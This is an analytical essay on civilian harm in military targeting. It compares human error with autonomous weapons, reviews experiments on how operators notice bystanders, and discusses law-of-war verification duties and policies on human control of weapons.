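People often misidentify targets, though critics of autonomy tend to assume that a person in control would notice the civilian and hold fire. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, cite an estimate that nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification.

In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had come under attack every day for the previous week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon across their back. Nobody on the ridge was wearing a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

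The soldiers were present, attentive and free to refuse, but this full human control did not save the girls. Removing it would have helped only if a machine could have distinguished a sickle from a rifle at that distance, or would have waited longer before attacking.

Forces in Afghanistan later reduced civilian harm without autonomous weapons. After an attack at Bala Baluk in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate, the international force under General Stanley McChrystal changed how it planned operations. Planners studied the normal pattern of civilian life in an area before an attack and placed snipers in advance, so that troops would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. These changes moved decisions away from frightened people in the middle of a fight. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found in reviews of the war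 that civilian casualties caused by the force then fell, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among friendly troops.

Like the Somalia figures, this evidence is weak because it compares periods in which many things changed at once. It also does not support giving people less control, because McChrystal's force kept people in charge and had them make more of their decisions earlier, when they had time to think. The reforms suggest that a single last-moment approval is a poor safeguard on its own, which is a problem for any force that plans to rely mainly on human approval to protect civilians.

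Lewis also reported in 2013 that drones in Afghanistan had caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. Drones carry good cameras and precise weapons, and their crews can watch for hours, but Lewis argued that a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information had cancelled out these advantages. Good imagery may also have led forces to take less care over the rest of the process. The comparison does not measure the effect of autonomy, because people controlled both kinds of aircraft. The two may also have flown different missions, and the finding covers only one war and period. Even so, it is a reason not to predict civilian harm from the quality of a sensor.

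### Machines that have nothing to fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller summarise six reasons he gives. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so a force can risk losing it while it gathers more information. Its sensors may be better than human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can. It does not feel fear, anger or exhaustion. It is not subject to the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected aboard the *Vincennes*. When it works alongside soldiers, it can report their violations of the law.

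The first reason is strong when soldiers are in danger. The men at the observation post in Kunar may have fired partly because they expected the people on the ridge to fire first. A machine in their place could have waited, risking only its own destruction. But the advantage comes from keeping people out of danger, which a force can also do by having a person control the machine remotely. The drone crew members who misread the convoy in Uruzgan were already safe in Nevada, so replacing them with software would not have removed any fear for their lives.

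A machine waits before attacking only if its owner has designed it to. A commander who wants 1,500 targets a day may set it to attack as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, in which case its lack of fear would not make it wait.

Trabucco and Heller add evidence that combat impairs human attention. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure reduce performance, and stress can cause "perceptual tunneling". Soldiers are also more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy than for a friend, because they expect to meet the enemy. In one set of experiments, people who were holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

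Friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77 per cent. Like the civilian share in Gaza, this is a proportion of losses, not an error rate. It was high partly because Iraqi forces and all other causes destroyed only eight vehicles. Nobody can work out how often American crews were wrong without knowing how many vehicles they identified correctly.

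In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks calmly and acts as intended. In one scenario, a soldier meets children with toy guns. A rested soldier in a quiet street might read their mother's frightened face correctly and lower his weapon. But Heller argues that a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die would be very likely to make a serious mistake.

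People may also decide unfairly even when they see accurately. Heller describes experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or everyday objects. The officers could tell guns from phones equally well whatever the man's race, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In the responsibility model's terms, their criterion changed with the man's race while their sensitivity stayed the same. A machine's criterion can at least be a number that its users write down and inspect, whereas these officers may not have known that theirs varied.

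### Replies to the case for machines

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whose objections Trabucco and Heller also set out, doubts that machines could make the necessary distinctions. Sensors may detect that something is a human being but little else. The law of war contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Recognising a civilian often takes common sense and an understanding of the situation, which Sharkey thinks may be beyond computation.

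Recent progress in AI has weakened the last objection, since general-purpose models now solve many problems that seemed to need common sense. The missing definition is a harder problem. Whether a man carrying boxes is helping fighters may depend on facts that no camera can record, however capable the software. A person watching the same video would lack those facts too, so this is a stronger reason to hold fire than to keep a human in control.

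Human error also differs from machine error in how it spreads. Two crews may make different mistakes about the same scene, and one may correct the other. Copies of the same software will tend to make the same mistake in similar scenes, so an error that a developer fails to find could affect hundreds of strikes. But correcting the software once could correct every copy. Which effect is larger would depend on how quickly a force learns about its mistakes, which it may never do if it does not investigate civilian deaths.

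Both sides argue mostly about identifying the target. Trabucco and Heller propose comparing soldiers and machines in two scenarios, one with a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and one with a group of women cutting grass with sickles. They break each scenario into the separate judgements an attacker must make, such as whether the vehicle is a truck and whether the truck is civilian. Researchers would measure how well people and machines make each judgement now, estimate how much each could improve, and work out when each would do better. But neither scenario includes a bystander next to a legitimate target, so a machine could do well in both and still kill bystanders when it attacks legitimate targets.

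Heller does address collateral harm directly, mainly through precision. A small autonomous drone that kills one person with a few grams of explosive would be expected to do no incidental damage if it hit the right person. This is a better argument for small warheads than for autonomy, because a person could steer the same drone and bystanders would benefit just as much. In the formula above, precision lowers k, while the dispute over human control concerns s.

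He makes a more useful point about time. A cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to reach its target, and civilians may arrive after anyone last checked the area. Software on the weapon could check again in the final seconds and divert the missile if it detected people, which might save a pedestrian whom no operator could have saved. This need not take away anyone's power to refuse an attack, because a force could still require a person to approve every strike and let the software cancel a strike after approval.

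Heller finds a different objection most persuasive. If autonomous weapons reduce soldiers' deaths, democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. He adds that critics understate the problem, because fewer civilian deaths would also make war more acceptable. In terms of the earlier example, a lower rate of harm could itself cause more strikes and a higher total. Heller points out that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect, so he considers this an objection to modern warfare more than to autonomy.

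### The missing comparison

Trabucco and Heller wrote that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers was "entirely non-existent". None of the experiments on cueing and machine advice compared how many bystanders would have died when a person had to approve an attack, could veto it, or had only set limits beforehand.

A simulator could test this without endangering anyone. Researchers would assign crews at random to one of those three grades of control and give them all the same targets, video, weapons, rules and time. In a few scenes, a civilian would walk into the danger area after the software had marked the target. The researchers would mainly measure the proportion of those scenes in which the attack went ahead. They would also have to count legitimate targets that escaped, because a crew or machine could avoid harming bystanders by never firing. Eye tracking would help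 separate crews who never looked at the civilian from those who looked and attacked anyway.

Civilians would have to be rare, or watching for them would become routine, as it may have done in the Army's checkpoint experiment. Suppose a civilian appeared in one scene out of 50, and the researchers wanted to detect a rise in fatal misses from 30 to 50 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, they would need about 90 scenes with a civilian under each grade of control. If each crew worked through 50 scenes, one of which contained a civilian, the experiment would take about 270 crews. That is a large number, but Holbrook's team tested 423 people online, and a version with individual operators would be easier to run.

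Holding the pace constant would isolate the direct effect of control, but forces often reduce human control in order to attack faster, and the faster pace may itself cause some of the harm. Researchers could run half of the crews at a slow pace and half at a fast one under each grade of control. If fewer bystanders survived under a veto than under individual approval only when the pace was fast, slowing down might be a better remedy than requiring approval. Another group could set its own pace, which would show whether crews with less control over each attack choose to make more attacks, and how that affects total harm.

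## What helps operators notice civilians near a target?

Some measures help an operator notice a person already on the screen, and others supply information about people who are not on it. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but mostly on tasks such as steering robots, controlling air traffic and searching for letters. Hardly any of the tests included a civilian, and none examined a real attack with a civilian next to a legitimate target.

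### Interrupting the operator

An ordinary alarm adds something to the display, so it helps little if the operator never looks away from the main picture. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing the picture instead. Their 23 participants, French defence staff, steered a real ground robot by video and tried to read the messages on the two sides of a metal target. While the participants were busy, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took over and headed back to base. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode flashed twice and the mission label changed to "Back to base". Participants had practised this event and knew they should let the robot return.

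With the ordinary display, 8 of 12 people kept trying to read the target. They were surprised by the robot's behaviour, but said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The other 11 participants had a display that interrupted them in three steps:

1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds.
3. The video returned, with the explanation over it for three more seconds.

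All 11 noticed the low battery, and 10 let the robot go. The other thought that enough power remained and carried on deliberately.

The design is based on a theory that people must disengage their attention from one thing before they can shift it to another. An alarm gives them something to shift it to but may not make them disengage. When the video disappeared, 9 of the 11 people looked at another part of the display within a second, and 5 of those looked straight at the battery gauge. After the battery event, people with the ordinary display spent 91 per cent of their time looking at the video, compared with 60 per cent for those with the interruption.

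If the interruption had no effect, a difference this large in people's decisions would occur only about one time in a hundred. But with 11 people, the true success rate could be from about 59 to nearly 100 per cent. It is also unclear which part of the interruption worked. These participants saw an explanation in the middle of the screen, and the robot stopped while they read it. No group saw the explanation without losing the video, so a plain message in the same place might have worked as well.

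The result is even harder to apply to a strike. The task involved no weapon and put nobody at risk, and the computer had detected the low battery. Targeting software can't interrupt an operator because of a pedestrian it hasn't detected. A force could use eye tracking to interrupt the picture when operators have stared at the target for too long, but the road would usually be empty, and crews might learn to wait for the picture to return.

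Removing the picture could also cause an accident. A crew might lose the truck and have to identify it again, or lose sight of the aimpoint while guiding a missile. Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only when ordinary alerts have failed and the danger is serious.

Gentler interruptions may be safer. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites several studies in which removing information from one part of a display for about a fifth of a second was enough to break attentional tunnelling. In *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020), the screens of 22 air traffic controllers flashed a faint orange-red for 0.3 seconds, without hiding the traffic. The controllers reacted faster with the flash, although nobody had told them what it meant. The half who worked out its purpose detected 91.7 per cent of the events, so it would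 probably help to explain the flash to crews beforehand.

Another idea is to dim whatever a person is staring at. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026), a design paper, makes an untested prediction about how this could go wrong for a bassist who watches the band's leader too much. The bassist still needs to see the leader, and if their gaze settles somewhere else, the system may dim that too. A drone operator likewise still needs to see the target.

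### Alerting only people who have not looked

People learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, so it may help to alert operators only when they have missed something. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they failed to notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message or a flashing box, but nothing appeared if they were already looking at the right place.

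Participants scored higher with the alerts overall, but the improvement was clear only among those who received the alerts in their second session, when they also had more practice. If practice and the alerts each add a fixed amount to a score, people who got the alerts second gained from both in the same session. People who got them first had the alerts in one session and the extra practice in the other, and their two scores were about equal. On this assumption, the alerts helped about as much as one session of practice.

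The score combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes, but did not take civilians into account. In interviews, 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the alerts. That suggests the alerts were not annoying, but makes it harder to know how they helped.

A sound can alert someone who is looking at the wrong screen, though busy people often miss sounds too. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, people missed 2 per cent of alarms when they only had to listen, 29 per cent when they were also guiding simulated aircraft and the mental work was light, and 46 per cent when it was heavy. Giving them more aircraft to watch at the edges of the display made no significant difference. Lavie's load theory predicts the opposite, that visual demands cause more misses than mental ones.

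### Marking civilians as well as targets

If a box around a truck makes it stand out, a box around a pedestrian should too. In the earlier SEEV example, giving the woman in the doorway the same salience as the truck would raise her share of the operator's glances from 7 to 27 per cent. The chance that the operator never looks at her would fall from about one in three to about one in a hundred. This prediction is based on invented numbers, and the Army's checkpoint experiment could not test it because the software marked civilians only by mistake.

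A display that marks everyone may become too cluttered to help. Jei and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Frame and others on two aids for military intelligence. One marked every person and vehicle in a scene, while the other marked only the most relevant things, including easily missed ones such as weapons and gas canisters. Participants identified the essential elements better with the second aid, which marked fewer things overall.

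In a crowded market, a force could mark only the people and protected sites inside the weapon's danger area, or about to enter it. Each mark would be a reason to stop or wait. But somebody has to decide what counts as relevant, and software designed to pick out threats could leave civilians unmarked. Replacing the box with a softer highlight is unlikely to solve these problems, given the Army's weak results with such a highlight.

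Operators may also assume that a street is empty if the software marks no one there. Suppose an operator without the software misses half of the civilians near targets. The table gives the share missed when the software marks some of these civilians and the operator notices every mark.

| Civilians the software marks | Missed if the operator keeps looking | Missed if the operator relies on the marks |
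|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 70% |

Relying on good software would still be much better than having none, but relying on software that finds fewer civilians than the operator would have found alone makes things worse. Maven's first models reportedly performed poorly in new terrain, so a system that protects civilians in one country could endanger them in another if crews trust it equally in both. The middle column is probably optimistic because it assumes that the software and the operator miss different people, when both may have trouble detecting someone in deep shade.

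Marking does little about misidentification. If the software labels a farmer as a fighter, the box makes him easier to notice and no safer.

### Showing what the machine does not know

A display could show the software's confidence score for identifying an object as a truck. The score would apply only to the truck, not the road beside it, but it might still change how people search. Yeh and Wickens found that people noticed more unexpected objects when they knew the markers were sometimes wrong, so a low score might prompt an operator to look around, while a score of 99 per cent might make them less likely to do so.

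Other kinds of uncertainty are more directly relevant to civilians. Showing the date of the last picture would remind a reviewer that a family could have moved in since. Shading the areas that the software cannot see, such as the ground under trees in the Kabul courtyard, would make it harder to mistake an unsearched area for an empty one. These measures would not supply the missing information, but they could prompt someone to ask for it.

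No experiment seems to have tested whether any of these displays helps people notice civilians. Puscas warns that dashboards explaining how an AI system works add complexity, which can weaken human control. Reading a confidence score also leaves an operator less time to watch the road.

### Guiding the search

Software might help people search without knowing what it has found. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls on a mottled background, and tried three aids with about 20 people each:

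- a dot that jumped to a random place every half second
- a frame that moved outwards from the centre in a spiral, which people had orders to follow
- a yellow box around every letter, whether T or L

Only the boxes reduced misses, and they also slowed the search. The spiral didn't reduce misses, which suggests that people made to scan a whole picture can still miss things in it.

A follow-up study, *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), tracked people's eyes to find out why the boxes worked. The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, mainly by drawing people's eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped. Without boxes, people who missed a faint T had usually never looked close to it. With boxes, they looked nearer to it, and most of the remaining misses were Ts they had looked at but failed to recognise. In one of the two experiments, the boxes also slowed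 the search for easier targets.

Li's result is encouraging for infrared video, where software may be able to detect a warm shape without identifying it as a child, a fighter or an animal. A difference in tasks may explain why marking everything did worse in Frame's study. Li's participants were looking for one faint letter among 24 well-spaced ones, whereas intelligence analysts have to make sense of a whole scene. Marking every possible person may help most when the picture is poor and there are few people in it.

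The experiments used still images, and the T was present half the time. Crews would be watching video for something much rarer, and might stop checking boxes that almost never contained anything important.

### A second person who watches the surroundings

A force can also assign someone only to watch the surroundings. This person does not have to follow a truck or guide a missile, so neither task can hold their attention. There appear to be no direct tests of this arrangement, but results from Näsholm's alley footage suggest it might help. Everyone told to look for the woman found her, while most of those watching for threats did not report her. This comparison overstates the benefit, because an observer would not know whom to look for.

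The benefit of a second observer depends on whether both people miss the same civilians. If the operator misses half of the civilians and the observer misses a fifth, together they miss a tenth, provided their misses are unrelated. In a similar test in 2024, Li and colleagues showed each image twice to the same person. When the letters in the images were clear, misses were random, so someone who missed 10 per cent each time would miss about 1 per cent on both viewings. When some letters were faint, people often missed the same ones again. A second look is therefore better at correcting a lapse than at finding someone who is hard to see. A second person might do better than a second look, but the experiment did not test pairs.

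The observer's instructions matter too. People tend to miss rare events, and an observer told to report only civilians in danger may have nothing to report for weeks. Telling the observer to report everybody who enters the picture would make reporting more regular, as it was at the Army's checkpoint, where soldiers reported most of the civilians in windows.

An observer who watches for civilians needs the power to stop the attack. Before the Uruzgan strike, analysts in Florida reported children in the convoy, and the drone crew disputed the report. A busy crew may not hear a spoken warning, so giving the observer a switch that blocks the weapon would be safer than relying on the radio.

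Armed forces have often wanted fewer people per drone, which makes it harder to add a second observer. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes a study for a US Air Force programme meant to let one person manage several drones. Participants looked for targets on one, two or four videos at once, and the researchers expected the extra videos to increase mental work and reduce situation awareness. A second observer for every strike would also require more staff in a force that already lacks reviewers.

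### A wide view before release

Even a dedicated observer cannot see people outside the camera's view. In the Gaza beach strike, the camera may have been zoomed in too far on the suspects to show other children playing nearby. A rule could require the crew to zoom out and check the area before they release a weapon.

Zooming out makes people appear smaller on the screen. If the view becomes four times as wide, a pedestrian who was 40 pixels tall shrinks to 10 and may be hard to recognise as a person. A second camera on the surroundings avoids this problem.

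The area to check also depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive. Suppose the danger area has a radius of 20 metres and the missile flies for 30 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 metres in that time, so the crew would have to check everywhere within 62 metres of the target, nearly ten times the area. They would have to check much further for cars, and keep watching after release because they may still be able to steer the missile away.

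No experiment seems to have tested such a rule with strike crews. It would probably help most where a force can wait after finding someone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* recounts how Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, escorted an Army convoy that came under fire from a town in Afghanistan in 2010. Cantwell and his wingman chose not to bomb the firing positions because houses surrounded them. The fire was not seriously damaging the convoy, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later.

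### Training people to stop

Response inhibition is the ability to stop an action already started, such as squeezing a trigger. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) tested whether people can improve it. The 88 participants played a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii with a pistol-shaped controller. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, each room in the game held at least three armed enemies and one unarmed civilian, and players lost points for hitting civilians.

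The researchers randomly assigned 57 of the participants to three one-hour sessions of computer exercises in either response inhibition or visual search. People who trained in inhibition shot fewer civilians afterwards, while those who trained in search showed no change. Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) reports that the inhibition group also hit more of the right targets, so they had not simply become reluctant to shoot.

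This is one of the few experiments that counted harm to civilians, though the civilians were simulated. A player who starts to fire at an unarmed figure has already noticed it, so the training may help a soldier at a checkpoint, or a drone operator who sees a pedestrian in the last second before release. It would not help an operator who never sees the pedestrian. The search exercises seem closer to that problem, but they made no difference in the game.

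Later results are mixed. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, found that cognitive training improved the shooting of police officers who used their own weapons and live ammunition. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, ran a randomised trial in which 73 students practised finding a weapon among several pictures. One group had to ignore a distracting item while searching, and the other did not. The first group did no better than the second on a shoot-or-don't-shoot task, either straight after training or a month later.

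The trial is a reason to doubt that any exercise in self-control will make people safer with a weapon. It does not refute Biggs, because it used different exercises and only 49 people completed enough of the training to count.

Training people where to look is a more direct remedy for tunnelling. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets trained to control their gaze and attention made better decisions in live-fire video scenarios than cadets with traditional firearms training. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* later tested similar training. Both groups' decisions were already close to the maximum score, which left little room for improvement, but the gaze-trained cadets improved in how they carried out their responses. The cadets mainly had to judge a person in front of them, so neither experiment shows whether the training would help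 them notice a bystander.

### Checking the data for schools, hospitals and homes

Operators cannot see a family inside a building on screen, however closely they look, but software can search records of civilian sites near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one such tool, Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches within a set distance of a proposed target. The tool always searches the No Strike List, a worldwide list of protected sites. Commanders choose the distance, the other sources and how many times to run the check.

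A related Palantir application can use AI to look for signs of civilians in material such as photographs, videos and reports from aid workers. A user confirms or rejects each finding before it goes into the check. This could help an analyst who has only a file, because nobody could review all that material in the time available.

The check is limited by its sources, and the No Strike List can be out of date. An empty result may mean that there are no civilians nearby or that nobody has recorded them. At Minab, a search that included public websites might have identified the school. Someone would still have had to act on the result, and people reportedly ignored other warnings before that strike.

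Staff who repeatedly found no civilians after such warnings might stop taking them seriously. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 targets have civilians nearby, and that the check flags 90 of those and 180 of the other 900. Only a third of its 270 warnings would be right. In a dense city, nearly all the warnings might be right, but almost every target would have one, so staff would need to know how many people were at risk and when.

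Public information about the tool's performance comes mainly from Palantir's engineers, who demonstrated it at an exhibition. Their explanation of what it is meant to do is not evidence that it has reduced harm. A force could test it on past strikes by counting how many of the civilians later found dead it would have flagged, and how often it would have warned of civilians where there were none.

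Tools that help operators notice civilians also depend on commanders choosing to use them. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use them against a Chinese invasion fleet, with thousands of targets a day. He expects few civilians near ships and buried command posts. But a Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, warned that the speed of such a war would put civilians at much higher risk and that Chinese jamming could send weapons into civilian areas. Checking the area around the intended target would not protect people where a jammed missile landed.

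## Do rules requiring human control ensure that someone checks for civilians?

Commanders can choose whether to use a tool that searches for civilians, but the law of war obliges them to take precautions before any attack. The main duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They require a reasonable effort to protect civilians, but they don't require a person to watch the ground around a target until the weapon arrives. Newer rules about human control of weapons don't require this either.

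The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. But Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### What each duty requires someone to notice

Four duties bear on the truck and the pedestrian in the village:

| Duty | What someone must notice | With seconds left and the truck already marked |
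|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is military | Who is driving the truck, or what it carries | The operator can confirm that it is the same truck, but rarely who is in it |
| Take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm | Who is nearby, and whether another weapon or moment would spare them | The operator can usually only wait or hold fire |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Everyone within the weapon's reach, and how much the target matters | The operator may see people in the open, but not those indoors |
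| Cancel or suspend the attack if the facts turn out to be different | Any change since a commander approved the strike | The operator can notice a change around the truck only by looking beyond it |

According to Sari, the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war does not allow attacking someone merely because he is a man of military age. By that standard, an Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a person on Lavender's list was male did very little to verify the target, so nearly all of the verification had to come from the process that put the name on the list.

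The other duties cover the pedestrian. One expected death may not make the strike unlawful if the driver is important enough. But if the pedestrian will be clear of the road in ten seconds and the truck can't escape in that time, waiting is a feasible precaution. Firing at once could then break the law even if the death would not be excessive. The operator has to see the pedestrian to know there is a reason to wait.

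The duty to cancel an attack depends most directly on attention, because it applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An operator who is looking only at a truck won't notice a pedestrian near it. Read alone, the rule would therefore place a heavier duty on an operator who looks around than on one who doesn't. The duty to take feasible precautions reduces this problem, because operators can usually glance at the rest of the screen.

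### Verification after the weapon is switched on

Sari divides verification into four parts. Before a strike on the truck, people would have to:

1. gather information, such as video and phone records
2. assess how reliable that information is
3. decide whether the facts make the truck or its driver a lawful target, which Sari calls legal characterisation
4. confirm that the truck they are about to hit is the one they assessed, which Sari calls individuation.

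When a weapon finds its own targets, people and machines share this work. Sari gives two examples based on Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars when it detects their signals. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. Operators normally assign each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon searching for several types of vehicle in unknown positions.

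| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals, and the weapon listens for them | People define types of vehicle, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares the signal with the library | The weapon compares the image with features it has learned |
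| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon picks out one radar | The weapon picks out a vehicle and tracks it until impact |

In both cases, people also decide beforehand how close a match must be. They leave more of the work to the camera-guided weapon, because it relies on visual features as proxies for whatever makes a vehicle a lawful target. A farm vehicle with those features could count as a match. Sari warns that if the weapon also adjusts its own target profiles as it learns, it starts to become unclear whether it is applying people's legal decision or remaking it.

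Sari's central argument is that the duty to verify targets applies to the specific object under attack, not to its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. If people do not know which object a weapon will find when they launch it, they cannot yet have verified that the object is a lawful target.

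The same reasoning applies to proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Nobody can estimate the harm around a target without knowing where the target is, so Sari concludes that the rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross instead holds that operators must complete verification before launch. On that view, a commander who could not judge in advance what the weapon might attack would seem unable to use it lawfully.

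Sari's argument establishes when a person or machine must check, but not that either will. A Harpy could do its share of the verification perfectly and still kill a family living beside a radar, because the radar's signal gives no information about who is nearby. The weapon can also search for two and a half hours, so a planner's last look at the area may be at least that old when it strikes.

A force could deal with this by keeping a video link to the weapon, or by adding software that looks for people near the target. Otherwise it would have to send the weapon only where it could be confident that no civilians would be near anything the weapon might find. That may be possible at sea or in open desert, but very hard in a town.

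### Speed and numbers

A person using an AI decision-support system still chooses the target, so the danger is in how that person weighs the harm to civilians. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) argues that such systems can turn a legal and moral judgement into a calculation. Casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and risk scores express civilian harm as numbers. When software produces these numbers quickly and for many targets, commanders may start to use them in place of their own judgement.

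Dorsey also criticises the common belief that errors in these systems matter little because a person will correct them later. That belief is least justified when the person has little time or is prone to automation bias. Dorsey accepts that these systems can help protect civilians, but warns that their speed and scale may increase civilian harm overall.

A single casualty estimate can leave out information that a commander needs. Suppose that software estimates an average of two civilian deaths for each of two strikes. In the first, two people live in the target building and would certainly die. In the second, there is a one-in-ten chance that 20 people have gathered in the building, and somebody could find out by looking. If a casualty cut-off were the only test, the commander would treat the strikes alike and might never ask for an image showing whether the 20 people were there, which could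 save their lives.

Commanders can also use numbers to confront harm that they would otherwise ignore. Holewinski objected for this reason when US doctrine dropped its casualty cut-off value. In the Belgian experiment, a computer's recommendation slightly improved the cadets' choices, but the cadets were comparing numbers of deaths. To judge proportionality, commanders must compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.

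Dorsey's argument is plausible but largely untested. An estimate is useful as long as the commander knows what it leaves out. The US method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, so someone still needs to watch the road even when the estimate is correct.

### The case that nobody has to watch

The opposing view is that the law requires reasonable conduct and does not guarantee a result. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military. Sari recounts that Britain objected to this duty as absolute and unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring what is "feasible". Many states define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. For example, a commander may consider the risk to troops who would have to gather more information, or the need for a drone elsewhere.

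Britain also declared that commanders have to act on the information reasonably available to them at the time. On this view, a strike that kills an unseen pedestrian can be lawful if those responsible made a reasonable effort to find out who was there. Artillery crews have long fired at places they could not see. A ship's automatic gun may have seconds to stop a missile over open water, and requiring someone to study the surroundings first could get the crew killed without protecting anyone.

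This objection to requiring a human observer for every attack is sound, but it is less convincing when a force has created its own shortage of time. If a commander allows 20 seconds per target, the analyst cannot feasibly find a recent picture of the house. But the commander could have allowed half an hour, and the duty falls on commanders as well as analysts. Sari cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence.

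The Danish and Norwegian military manuals also require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even after putting it on an approved list. A force following that rule could not rely on an old entry for a building such as the school at Minab if more recent information was reasonably available.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". If a force attacked 100 people who were each, on the evidence, 60 per cent likely to be a lawful target, every attack could meet Norway's standard, yet about 40 of those people would not be lawful targets. Sari prefers a flexible standard that takes account of both the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. All of these standards concern the target's status, so an attacker can be certain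 that a truck is a lawful target without knowing whether civilians are on the road near it.

### "Control" and "judgment"

The ICRC and many campaigners want the law to protect what they call "meaningful human control", which has no agreed legal definition. Most versions would require people to understand the weapon, know the situation in which they are using it and be able to intervene. The ICRC has also proposed limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate, including restricting them to places without civilians. That restriction could protect a pedestrian even if nobody notices them.

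The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, as saying that the January 2023 revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate the weapons must also use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

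Requiring "human judgment" and requiring "meaningful human control" can lead to different results. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for artillery for one hour. The US government has explained that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The commander may therefore have exercised enough judgment before launch. Under a strict version of meaningful human control, someone would also need to know what the weapon had found and be able to stop it.

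Neither phrase would ensure that the operator looks beside the target. In the village example, the operator has a live picture and can hold fire, which would satisfy most definitions of control, but still misses the pedestrian. A rule can give people the chance to notice civilians, but whether they do also depends on their workload, their instructions and what else is on the screen.

The 2023 directive sets no minimum time per target and no limit on an operator's workload, and it does not require the operator to see the scene. It does require a weapon to finish its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. But the people using the weapon choose that period and area.

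According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline at early September.

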